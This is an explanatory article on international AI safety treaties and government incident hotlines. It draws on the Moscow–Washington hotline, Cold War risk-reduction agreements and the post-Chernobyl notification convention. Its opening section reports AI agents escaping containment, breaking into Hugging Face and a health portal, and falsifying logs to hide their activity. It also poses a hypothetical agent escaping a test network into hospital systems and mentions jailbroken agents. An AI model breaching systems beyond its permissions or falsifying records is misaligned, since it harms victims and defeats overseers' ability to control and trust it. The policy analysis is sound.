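# International treaties on AI safety and AI incident hotlines between governments

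## What a treaty and a hotline between governments do

Treaties and hotlines are the two main tools governments have for cooperating on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. It can limit what each state builds or require each to report certain events. A hotline is a standing communication link that governments set up in advance for urgent messages. The best-known one has connected Moscow and Washington since 1963. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, theft or unexpected behaviour causes or nearly causes serious harm.

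In a hypothetical case, a laboratory in country A is testing an AI agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an agent as an AI that can make plans, work through multi-step tasks and act on its environment, for example by creating files or taking actions on the web, with little to no human oversight. The engineers have given the agent a computer-security exercise on what they believe is a closed network. The agent reaches the internet through a gap in the network, breaks into a poorly protected server in country B and then gets into the hospital computers connected to it. The hospital's records system stops working, and ambulances start going to other towns. Technicians trace the traffic to country A, and the government of B has a few hours to decide whether a foreign state is attacking it.

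Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, gave the American broadcaster VOA nearly the same example of what a US–China channel would deal with: an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Parts of the case have already happened. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. VOA reports nearly 700 agents, while 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that over a thousand coordinated the escape and the attack. Hugging Face did not know who was responsible until OpenAI came forward, according to a Wall Street Journal passage in Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem*.

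Both companies are American, so no government had to guess at a foreign state's intentions. Stella Biderman, who runs the non-profit research group EleutherAI, said at the time that people would have treated the same act by a Chinese model as cyberwarfare. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, but Australia and the United States are allies and had little reason to suspect each other.

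### An accident that looks like an attack

Officials in B can see traffic and damage, but a military operation by A, a criminal group using a model from A, and a laboratory's mistake would all leave that same evidence. An attack might call for retaliation, a crime for a request to A's police, and a mistake for a telephone call and a claim for compensation. If B guesses wrong, it may respond to a mistake with an act that A sees as the start of a conflict.

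This is the misperception problem, which comes from a lack of information. Neither government wants a confrontation over a misconfigured network, and people in A have the facts that B lacks. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent similarly said that the American talks with China are meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

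A hotline lets the people who know about an incident quickly reach those who must decide how to respond. In the hospital case, the laboratory notices that something has gone wrong with its agent and tells its own government. An official in A then calls a counterpart in B, whose name and number are already on file, and explains which machines the agent is using and what the engineers are doing to stop it. B can also call A to ask about the problem before the laboratory has noticed anything. This may be more common, since the victim often notices the damage first.

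The call may not convince B, because a government that had ordered an attack would also describe it as an accident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said in November 2026 that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Details that B can check for itself are worth more than assurances. For example, A could announce the minute at which the laboratory will cut the agent off, and B could check that the traffic stops then. An attacker could do the same only by giving up the attack. The laboratory's own records are weaker evidence than they seem. VOA reports that the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs, so A could pass on a false account in good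 faith.

### Four risks that cross borders

The stray agent in the hospital is an example of what researchers call loss of control, although it fits some definitions better than others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves "loss of control scenario" for general-purpose AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. If the laboratory in A can still switch its agent off, the hospital case does not meet that definition. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, defines the term more broadly, as the risk that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. An agent that engineers could stop but had failed to direct would come much closer to meeting this second definition. Two governments that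 used the same phrase in an agreement could therefore disagree about whether the hospital case counted.

A stolen model could also be used to attack the same hospital. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies them and has enough computers can run the model without its developer's safeguards, so a thief in a third country could attack B with A's model. A's government might truthfully deny any part in the attack, but it would still be important for it to tell B that the weights had been stolen.

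Non-state groups can also do harm with models they have bought or downloaded. Center for AI Safety's *AI is assisting cyberattacks* explains that AI lets more people launch cyberattacks by lowering the skill required. Nonzero describes a scenario in which a group takes down part of the American power grid with a "jailbroken" agent, one that a user has persuaded or tricked into ignoring its safeguards. A hotline lets governments compare what they know about such a group, but it doesn't prevent the group from getting the agent.

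The fourth risk is that military systems act unexpectedly. Christian Ruhl, who manages a fund for reducing global catastrophic risks, gives an example in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024). An American autonomous system malfunctions in the South China Sea, or loses contact with the rest of its swarm, and American officers want the Chinese military to know that the system's actions are unintended. They may have only minutes to explain. Slovic and Lin (2026) add in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI can shorten that time further by speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information during a crisis.

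### Why talk does not stop a race

A hotline helps once the agent is out. Haste is one possible reason the laboratory ran the test on a network with a gap in it. Ruhl warns that rigorous testing "may fall by the wayside as competition heats up", and the competition between the two leading AI powers is close. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US National Security Council official, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. President Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times.

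Suppose that after the hospital affair, A and B consider a limit on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Neither government would let one of its laboratories train a frontier model above a certain size until the laboratory had shown that it could contain the agents built on the model. The governments measure size by training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model. They count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication.

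Each government can keep to the limit or secretly exceed it. The illustrative numbers below rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| | B keeps the limit | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by racing whether B keeps the limit (4 against 3) or races (2 against 1). B faces the same choice, so both race and each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had kept the limit. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even when the governments understand each other perfectly, because the problem is one of incentives rather than information. A could call B on the hotline and promise to keep the limit, but B knows that A would gain from breaking the promise, and A knows the same about B.

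Verification, the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement, changes the sums. Let *p* be the chance that B detects A's cheating in time to respond by racing as well. A cheater then gets 2 if caught and 4 if not:

2*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 2*p*

That is less than the 3 A gets for keeping the limit whenever *p* is greater than one half. This threshold depends on how much A values a secret lead. If A values it at 10 instead of 4, cheating yields 10 − 8*p*, and B must catch it more than seven times in eight to make keeping the limit the better choice. So the more decisive a government thinks a lead in AI would be, the better the checks have to be before a limit is worth keeping. B also has to catch the cheating before the model is finished, because it gains little from discovering it afterward.

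Governments may not rank the outcomes this way. A government that fears the technology more than it wants a lead might rate joint restraint a 4 and racing alone a 3. It would then keep the limit as long as it expected the other side to do the same. Promises would matter more in that case, but their value is limited because even a government that meant to race would prefer its rival to hold back (3 against 2), so it would make the same promise as an honest one. A treaty with verification gives each side a reason to believe the other's promise.

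Dialogue may still affect which of the two rankings applies. McGuire thinks it could help both governments understand the risks of advanced AI, and a government that came to see an unsafe race as dangerous to itself would place less value on leading alone. It is hard to tell from outside whether this is happening. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

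### From a signature to a binding duty

If A and B did agree on their limit, they would still have to take several steps before it became legally binding. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the standard rules. It covers any written agreement between states that international law governs, "whatever its particular designation". An "accord" or a "protocol" can be a treaty, and the title normally has no overriding legal effect, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*. An agreement's status depends on whether the governments meant it to create legal rights and duties.

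Signature usually comes first, and in most important treaties it does not yet bind the state. It expresses the state's willingness to continue the treaty-making process, according to the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The signatory's one duty in the meantime is to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. If A signed the limit on Monday and approved the largest training run in its history on Tuesday, B would have grounds to complain. Some treaties, mostly routine ones between two states, bind on signature alone.

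A state then ratifies the treaty, which means it consents to be bound. The gap between the two steps gives a government time to win approval at home and pass the laws it needs. In A's case that would probably include a law that lets officials inspect laboratories.

A treaty's duties begin when it enters into force. The treaty normally sets the condition for this, often a fixed number of ratifications, and may require that certain states be among them. An AI treaty might include such a requirement so that small states without large laboratories could not bring it into force by themselves. Once the treaty is in force, each party must carry it out in good faith and cannot use its own domestic law as an excuse for failing to. No world police force enforces these duties. The main remedy in the Vienna Convention is that if one side of a two-party treaty seriously breaches it, the other may suspend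 or end it, but this depends on someone being able to detect the breach.

A state may withdraw from a treaty according to the treaty's own terms. If the treaty has no exit clause, a state may leave only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. If a treaty limits AI training, the notice period gives the remaining parties time to react before the departing state may lawfully exceed the limit.

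States that cannot yet agree on a number can start with a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and institutions and leaves detailed limits to later agreements. These later agreements, called protocols, are treaties that states join separately. The standard example is the protection of the ozone layer, for which governments adopted a general convention in 1985 and added specific obligations in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. A and B could likewise commit now to the safe testing of agents and agree on the FLOP number later.

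### Agreements short of a treaty

Governments often prefer a political commitment, which is a joint statement or understanding that is not legally binding. The *Treaty Reference Guide* notes that states often choose the word "declaration" deliberately, to show that they are stating aspirations and do not intend to create obligations. A political commitment needs no ratification, so it can take effect on the day leaders announce it, but they can drop it just as quickly.

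A confidence-building measure lowers the risk of misreading the other side without limiting its forces or technology. Examples include joint exercises and advance notice of missile launches. Ruhl counts an AI hotline among these measures and suggests that governments could build a dedicated line or agree to discuss AI incidents on existing lines.

A hotline obliges governments to report incidents only if it comes with a notification duty, an obligation to tell another government when a certain kind of event occurs. This duty can be set out in a treaty or, with less force, in a political commitment. Governments also need a notification threshold, the agreed test of when an incident must or should be reported. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines an AI incident as any event in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes consequences such as injury, disruption to critical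 infrastructure, infringement of rights or property loss. That may be a sensible definition for a national register, but a hotline that carried every such incident would be in constant use. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count under the US–China agreement, and who sits at each end of the line.

The duty to report also has to apply to companies within each country. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such a rule in the hospital case, the laboratory might keep quiet until morning, and the official in A who answers B's call at three o'clock would truthfully say that A knows nothing about the incident.

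## The Moscow–Washington hotline and the agreements built on it, 1962–1991

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two governments came close to war. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President John F. Kennedy seeking a way to end the crisis. The American telegram in *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (Khrushchev, 1962) shows how slowly the letter travelled. A messenger handed it to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m., the embassy's translation is marked 7 p.m., and the text went to the White House at 9:15 p.m. Washington time. Moscow was seven hours ahead, so delivery took about eleven and a half hours.

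Other letters may have taken longer. The historian Serhii Plokhy says in the JFK Library's *Black Saturday* that translating, encoding, decoding and delivering one could take up to 24 hours. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled that a messenger collected the embassy's telegrams for Western Union, and that embassy staff could only pray the messenger would not stop to chat with a girl on the way.

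The delays made it harder to tell what the other side wanted. Plokhy says that Khrushchev woke on the 27th, saw that the Americans had not invaded Cuba and decided to demand more. His new demand reached Kennedy's advisers only hours after the milder letter. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller 2020) describes how they had to make decisions by guessing what lay behind two contradictory messages. The next day the Soviets agreed to remove the missiles and, to save time, read their message on Radio Moscow as well as sending it through diplomats. The broadcast reached the White House first, through American and British monitors, according to the CIA's *Message from Moscow*. Kennedy answered it before he had the official text.

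### The 1963 memorandum

The idea of a direct link was at least four years old by then. Both governments had included better communications in their 1962 disarmament proposals, but the Soviet Union offered them only as part of a much larger programme. In December 1962 the United States proposed several measures, including the link, that the two sides could adopt one at a time. The Soviet Union accepted the link in April 1963, and negotiators signed a memorandum of understanding in Geneva on 20 June. The memorandum was the first arms control agreement between the two countries alone. It entered into force on signature, and the link began operating on 30 August.

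The memorandum is three short paragraphs long, with the practical details in an annex. Both texts are in Aerospace Corporation's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the United States of America and the Union* (1963). Each government had to keep its end of the link running continuously and deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government. Neither had to answer a message, and the text does not list the events that called for using the link. The Americans had argued that naming every situation in advance was neither necessary nor desirable, and suggested keeping the line for emergencies that moved too fast for normal diplomacy.

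The hotline consisted of teleprinters, machines that type out text sent over a wire. The main cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier served for coordination between the operators and as a backup if the cable failed. The cable was cut in 1965, when a Finnish farmer ploughed through it. People still mistake the hotline for a red telephone, and the State Department's *Cuban Missile Crisis* describes it as "a direct telephone link".

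Moscow sent its messages in Russian and Washington sent its messages in English, so each country gave the other four sets of its own teleprinters, with a year's spare parts. The Soviet Union paid to rent the cable from Moscow to Helsinki, the United States paid for the stretch from Washington to London, and they split the cost of the part in between.

Neither government wanted to show the other how it protected its secrets, so they used an encryption method that needs no secret machinery. The sending machine combined each character of the message with a random character from a punched paper tape, and the receiving machine used an identical tape to remove the random characters. As long as no outsider copies a tape and no tape is used twice, an eavesdropper learns nothing from the coded text. Each government made the tapes for its own messages and sent copies to the other government through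 that government's embassy.

The American terminal was in the Pentagon, where military communicators and Russian translators worked in shifts. According to a press report of the time in Real Time 1960s' *Moscow Washington Hot Line Up and Running*, Soviet sources said the Moscow terminal was in the Kremlin, near Khrushchev's office. The operators tested the line every hour, the Americans on even hours and the Soviets on odd ones. They sent passages from literature and reference books that nobody could mistake for a political message.

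Officials preferred text because mistakes and angry exchanges were more likely in a telephone call, where interpreters would have had to work quickly. A leader who receives a written message can show it to advisers before answering. The receiving government also does its own translation and can check the original if a phrase looks odd, which proved useful in 1967.

In 1971 the two governments agreed to add satellite circuits to the hotline, and these came into operation in 1978. In 1984 they agreed to add fax machines so that they could send maps and drawings. Miller says the fax link was working by 1986, while Electrospaces (2012), a website on secure government communications, dates it to 1988. Since 2008 the hotline has been a secure computer link that carries e-mail.

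### Four recorded uses

The line carried only tests and routine traffic for almost four years. At 7:59 a.m. on 5 June 1967, the first day of the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours, it brought a message from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. The Soviet Union backed the Arab side and the United States backed Israel. The State Department's *Editorial Note* identifies Kosygin's message as the first substantive one. He and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged 20 messages before the war ended on 10 June.

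The exchange began awkwardly. Before starting, the Soviets asked more than once whether Johnson was physically at the machine. The American operators asked their Moscow colleagues how to address Kosygin, and Johnson's first message accordingly went to "Comrade Kosygin". Dobrynin, who was at the Moscow end, later said the Soviets wondered whether the president was making fun of them. The story comes from Llewellyn Thompson, a veteran American ambassador to Moscow who sat with Johnson during the exchanges and went through the messages again for the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

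On 6 June Johnson asked Kosygin to support a United Nations resolution for a ceasefire and a withdrawal of forces. Despite the fast link between the two capitals, Kosygin took more than eight hours to reply. By then his own ambassador at the United Nations had agreed to a ceasefire with no withdrawal, a worse result for Moscow's allies. Thompson thought the Americans would probably have accepted the earlier wording.

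Thompson's best example of the hotline being useful was from 8 June. Israeli forces had attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and the United States was sending aircraft there. Soviet officers who saw American warplanes heading toward the fighting might have concluded that the United States was joining in. Johnson told Kosygin about the torpedoing and the flight, and Thompson said this made a big impression on the Russians. The Soviets had some means of checking Johnson's account because their submarines were watching the American fleet.

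Two days later, as Israeli forces advanced in Syria, Kosygin wrote that unless they stopped within hours, the Soviet Union would take steps, "including military", that might lead to a clash between the two powers. Thompson checked the Russian text to confirm that it contained those two words. The notes on the messages in the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* give the timing of that morning's exchange to the minute.

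| Kosygin's message sent | With Johnson | Time taken | Johnson's next message sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:48 a.m. | 9:05 a.m. | 17 minutes | 9:39 a.m. |
| 9:44 a.m. | 10:05 a.m. | 21 minutes | 10:58 a.m. |
| 11:31 a.m. | 11:43 a.m. | 12 minutes | 11:58 a.m. |

Transmitting and translating a message now took about a quarter of an hour, down from half a day. Most of the delay now came from deciding what to say. Even at this speed, Kosygin's second message was probably not an answer to Johnson's first reply, because it left Moscow only five minutes after that reply had gone out.

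Some of Johnson's advisers worried that too polite an answer would look like backing down. Johnson sent a calm reply, but he also ordered the Sixth Fleet, the American naval force in the Mediterranean, to turn east. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, pointed out that Soviet submarines would report the turn to Moscow at once, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*. Tension eased later that morning as the fighting in Syria died down.

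Historians disagree about what the exchange achieved. Desmond Ball, an Australian defence scholar, thought the warnings and reassurances may have prevented a clash. Miller thinks the hotline made the crisis worse at this moment, because it brought Johnson a threat that he responded to by sending warships. He also notes that the war was ending anyway, since Israel had taken the territory it wanted. Both readings fit the record, and the messages alone seem unlikely to settle the matter.

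The line served a different purpose in December 1971, during a war between India and Pakistan. President Richard Nixon wanted the Soviet Union to restrain India, with which it had close ties. His *Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev* (1971) ended with the warning that "time is of the essence to avoid consequences neither of us want". Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, later wrote that the aim was to keep up the pressure. Moscow replied only that it was finding out how things stood in India and would report back (State Department, *Message From the Soviet Leadership to President Nixon*, 1971). Kissinger believed that American messages and fleet movements led the Soviets to press India into a ceasefire that saved West Pakistan. *Superpower Relations* contrasts his and Nixon's memoirs with nearly every other account of the American response. Even in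 Kissinger's account, the hotline was one of several channels, and nobody can separate its effect from that of the ships.

In October 1973 Israel was again at war with Egypt and Syria. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, used the hotline to protest that Israel was breaking a ceasefire and had trapped an Egyptian army, according to documents published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. The first copy of his message, *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (Brezhnev, 1973), arrived at 12:36 p.m. on 23 October. Nixon replied at 1:10 p.m., promising to insist that Israel respect the ceasefire and asking Brezhnev to speak to the Egyptians. The exchange did not prevent the worst moment of the war, which came a day later, when Brezhnev sent a more alarming letter through his embassy and the United States raised the alert level of its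 forces worldwide, including its nuclear forces. Radchenko (2018), in *Stumbling Toward Armageddon*, blames the episode on bad crisis management rather than Soviet aggression.

The last of the four uses is the least well documented. President Jimmy Carter said that he sent the toughest message of his presidency over the hotline after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. The message did not reverse the invasion, but that can hardly have been a realistic aim.

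### Rules for when to call

The memorandum left each leader to decide what was worth a message. An agreement signed on 30 September 1971, the same day as the satellite upgrade, dealt with part of that question. The Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, usually called the Accidents Measures Agreement, requires each side to tell the other about three kinds of event:

- an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon
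- unidentified objects on its missile warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems
- a planned missile launch that will go beyond its own territory in the direction of the other country

A government must immediately report an event of the first two kinds if it could create a risk of nuclear war. Each government judges that risk for itself, so one that feared embarrassment could decide that the risk was too small to report. The third duty applies before anything has gone wrong, and it is easier to check because the other side can see the launch. The 1971 agreement names the hotline as the main channel for urgent messages, which gave the line an agreed purpose as well as a technical specification. Later proposals for AI incidents borrow from this agreement and from the naval agreement that followed it.

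The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 dealt with a far more common problem. American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, and aircraft from each side flew low over the other's ships. A collision or a nervous gunner could have started a fight that neither government wanted. Under the agreement, ships watching the other navy must keep a safe distance. Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights on their bridges. Commanders use agreed signals to show what they are about to do, and each side gives several days' warning of exercises that endanger shipping or aircraft.

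The two navies also agreed to meet every year to review how the rules were working. At these meetings, officers could raise complaints about particular encounters and settle them with people who understood ship handling. Miller says the purpose was to let the navies resolve mishaps before they grew into a crisis between governments. The agreement does not limit the number of ships or where they may sail, which made it much easier to accept than a disarmament treaty. It also gives captains practical steps to take in the minutes before officials in Moscow or Washington learn of a problem.

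By the 1980s several American experts wanted a permanent institution as well. William Ury, a negotiation specialist, proposed in 1985 that the two countries run a joint crisis-control centre. In September 1987 the governments agreed on a looser version, with a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital, run by that country's government and connected to the other by a dedicated link. Staff are on duty around the clock. They exchange notifications in fixed formats, with a set place for each item, such as the date, time and area of a missile launch. This helps duty officers translate and check messages quickly and notice missing details.

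The centres handle routine communication, for which a leaders' line is poorly suited. They became the channel for the information that arms control treaties require the two sides to exchange and, since 2013, for some messages about cyber incidents. Because traffic is regular, the staff know their equipment and their counterparts. The centres weren't meant to replace the hotline, and their duty officers can't negotiate on a president's behalf.

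The 1971 and 1987 agreements have no expiry date, and the 1972 agreement renews automatically unless one side gives notice. Public evidence on whether the arrangements still work in practice is patchy. According to *In Case of Emergency* (Maranzani, 2013), which its publisher last updated in May 2025, the hotline was still in use. But in November 2024 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, told reporters that the presidents were not using their secure line at that time. The next day Russia fired a new type of missile at Ukraine, about half an hour after warning the United States through the risk reduction centres.

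The centres now carry fewer messages than they once did. In 2023 Russia stopped sending most of the notifications required by New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Other agreements cover launch warnings. The 1972 rules for conduct at sea and in the air above it have not prevented every dangerous encounter. In March 2023, for example, a Russian fighter collided with an American surveillance drone over the Black Sea.

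### Do hotlines reduce the risk of war?

The theory is plausible because few leaders would start a nuclear war on purpose. Accident and misunderstanding are likelier causes, and quick explanations can help with both. Thomas Schelling, the American strategist who promoted the idea of a hotline from the late 1950s, thought it would also be useful during a war. The two sides might need to tell each other what limits they were observing, and they would need to communicate in order to stop fighting. Miller adds that setting up a hotline is a confidence-building measure, since it shows each side that the other takes the danger of accidents seriously.

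The case for the hotline rests much more on theory than on evidence. According to the Arms Control Association, an American research group, neither government has ever published an official list of when it used the line. The 1967 messages are public, but much of what is known about other exchanges comes from memoirs and scattered documents. Officials may prefer to release the exchanges that make them look good, and the most useful ones may still be secret. Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's defence secretary, said that the hotline had "proved invaluable in major crises", but this is difficult for outsiders to test.

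In December 1984 a Soviet missile went off course and crashed in Finland. Moscow is said to have used the hotline to explain the mistake, which is what the line was for, but the story seems to go back to a British tabloid and has little other support. A year earlier, some Soviet officials had feared that a NATO exercise called Able Archer was cover for a real attack, but no hotline message about it from either side is known.

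Even a complete archive would not show what would have happened without the hotline. Kennedy and Khrushchev got through the missile crisis without one, using letters and a radio broadcast. The fright that led them to build the hotline may also have made them and their successors more careful. If so, the calmer years that followed are little evidence that the hotline helped. Many other governments have since set up hotlines, but that is also weak evidence, because a hotline brings prestige as well. When the United States and India established one in 2015, an adviser to President Barack Obama described it as a secure line between close partners, not a crisis line.

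Researchers could learn something about hotlines from simulated crises in which only some teams have one. These games would show how players behave when they can talk, though players know that no lives are at stake. Until someone has run many such games, the strongest evidence for hotlines is a handful of cases like the *Liberty*, where a government had an innocent explanation for something alarming and used the hotline to deliver it in time.

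Critics object that a hotline can carry threats and lies just as quickly. Kosygin used the Moscow–Washington line to threaten and Nixon used it to apply pressure. Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution has warned that hotlines can be vehicles "for propaganda and deception". Threats are not always harmful. Kosygin's message of 10 June told Johnson how much Syria mattered to Moscow, which he might otherwise have learned in a worse way. Deception is a harder problem, and checkable details are the best protection against it, as in the hospital case. A hotline also depends on governments being willing to use it, and the United States has had trouble getting China to answer in a crisis.

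The hotline's speed can also cause problems. Eszter Simon and Agnes Simon, who studied the 1967 exchanges, found that leaders overlooked an important meeting between diplomats because news of it travelled more slowly than the hotline messages. A leader who feels obliged to answer within minutes may do so before the intelligence services and the foreign ministry have given their advice. The 1963 memorandum does not require a quick answer, however, and Johnson took 53 minutes over one of his replies on the most dangerous morning of the war.

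The line may also fail in a nuclear war, because its terminals are in capital cities, which would be among the first targets. A Harvard group warned in 1983 that it might not survive "any but the most limited nuclear exchange", and Ball wrote in 1991 that its designers had not built it for wartime. Both judgements are old, and the technical details of today's link are secret. Defenders reply that this is a reason to build a tougher line, and Ball thought the cost would be trivial compared with the possible benefit.

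A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear war is 1 in 100 each year, that a limited one would kill 1 million people and that an all-out one would kill 1 billion. Suppose also that a line able to survive the first strikes would keep one nuclear war in every thousand from growing from the limited kind into the all-out kind. The expected saving is

0.01 × 0.001 × 999 million ≈ 10,000 lives a year

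That would be an excellent return on the money spent on cables and satellites, but it assumes that the line helps. Leaders confident that they can always talk might take greater risks early in a war, and if this changed the outcome of one war in a thousand for the worse, the line would cause 10,000 deaths a year on average. Talking seems more likely to help, but two nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war that could provide evidence either way.

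## Treaties that oblige states to report accidents and outbreaks, 1986–2026

The 1963 memorandum let each leader decide whether to use the hotline, and the 1971 accidents agreement obliged only Moscow and Washington to call each other. Two later treaties, a 1986 convention on nuclear accidents and the International Health Regulations of 2005, which cover disease outbreaks, oblige almost every government to report certain dangers to an international agency. Governments wrote each treaty after one country had kept quiet about a danger that was crossing borders.

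### Chernobyl and the Swedish alarm

Early on Saturday 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine. On Monday morning, employees leaving the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden set off radiation monitors at the gate after crossing open ground. The plant's managers suspected a leak at Forsmark and sent away everyone not needed to run the reactors.

According to the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986), the institute heard about Forsmark at around 10 a.m. At 12:15 p.m. the news reached a defence laboratory that ran a network of air samplers to check other countries' compliance with nuclear test bans. The laboratory analysed a fresh sample from Stockholm, and the proportions of radioactive substances pointed to a reactor accident. Weather data showed that the air had come from the Baltic republics, Belarus and Ukraine. By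 about 1 p.m. the Swedes had ruled out their own reactors and had a list of five possible Soviet sites, including Chernobyl. They could have known sooner, since readings on some of the institute's own gauges had started to rise on Sunday.

The Soviet authorities denied that there had been an accident when the Swedish embassy in Moscow asked, according to the Kyiv Post. The Soviet leadership discussed Chernobyl the same day. In the minutes, in the National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo* (1986), Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, calls for a quick statement. Anatoly Dobrynin, the former ambassador to Washington, says the Americans will notice the radioactive cloud anyway. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, wants wording that will not cause panic, and suggests sending special information to friendly countries because they buy Soviet reactor equipment.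 The leaders decided to make an announcement to the press, but their list of decisions does not include a warning to any other government.

Moscow made the announcement that evening, nearly three days after the explosion. According to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986), Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet investigation, later said that officials had not understood the scale of the accident or realised that the contamination would leave the country. This is partly believable, because in the minutes the prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, says that the first reports on Saturday were fairly calm. But he also says that the cloud had reached Vilnius, several hundred kilometres to the north-west, on Sunday, so by then someone in Moscow had good reason to think it might reach Scandinavia.

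### What the 1986 convention requires

Austria's chancellor called for a treaty on early notification within weeks of the Chernobyl accident, as his foreign minister recalled in the IAEA's *Record of the First Plenary Meeting* (1987). Government experts drafted it in one four-week meeting that summer, according to a United Nations record. The IAEA's member states adopted it on 26 September 1986, and 50 countries signed it immediately. Three of them, Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway, agreed to be bound by signature alone, which was enough to bring the treaty into force a month later. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties, four of them international organisations.

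The duty to report depends on a test in Article 1 of the IAEA's *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986). A state must report an accident when:

- it involves a reactor or another listed civilian-type facility or activity, such as a fuel plant, a waste store or a shipment of radioactive material
- radioactive material has escaped or is likely to escape
- the release has crossed or may cross a border, and could matter for radiological safety in another state

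The test sets no numerical threshold, such as a quantity of radiation, and the state that had the accident applies it first. If Shcherbina's account was honest, the Soviet Union could have applied the test on 26 April and concluded that it had nothing to report.

The Netherlands suggested a simpler test, under which governments would voluntarily report any accident that led to emergency measures outside the plant's perimeter. An evacuation is easier for other governments to verify than a forecast of where a cloud will go. The conference referred this and similar proposals to the IAEA's board for later discussion. In 1987 the European Community adopted a rule close to the Dutch idea. It requires members to notify each other when they intend to take measures to protect their own population from a radiological accident.

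Once the test is met, the state must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the countries that may be affected what has happened, when and where. It must then promptly supply whatever it knows about the cause, the amount and type of material released, the weather, the measurements taken and the measures planned to protect people. Because it only has to report what it already knows, it cannot delay the first notification by saying that its investigation is unfinished. It must also send updates and, as far as is reasonably practicable, answer other countries' questions.

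The IAEA keeps a list of contact points that every party must staff at all hours, runs one itself and passes each notification on to other governments. The convention does not authorise it to announce an accident that the responsible state has not reported. To help with independent detection, a country that has no nuclear activities and borders a nuclear state outside the convention can ask the agency to study how to set up a radiation monitoring system. The agency's inspections of nuclear material are a separate matter, relevant to checking compliance with AI treaties.

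The convention does not cover nuclear weapons. After many governments objected, the five recognised nuclear powers promised to disclose weapons accidents that seemed likely to affect a neighbour. Egypt's statement on ratification, published by the IAEA, describes the five powers' readiness to do so as voluntary. In Hansard (1996), the record of the British Parliament, a defence minister said Britain's undertaking covered accidents to "military facilities or equipment" that might matter for another state's radiological safety. These pledges cover more than the 1971 agreement, which focuses on detonations, but they are political commitments.

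A state that stays silent faces no fine or other penalty under the convention. A dispute can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice after a year of failed talks, but any party may opt out of this, as the United States, the Soviet Union, China and France did when they signed. Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, called the text "the common denominator that was achievable today" but thought it would still help. The agency had published voluntary reporting guidelines in 1984, which the Soviet Union had helped to draft, and Blix pointed out that an obligation is different from a guideline.

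### Fukushima and a leak nobody claimed

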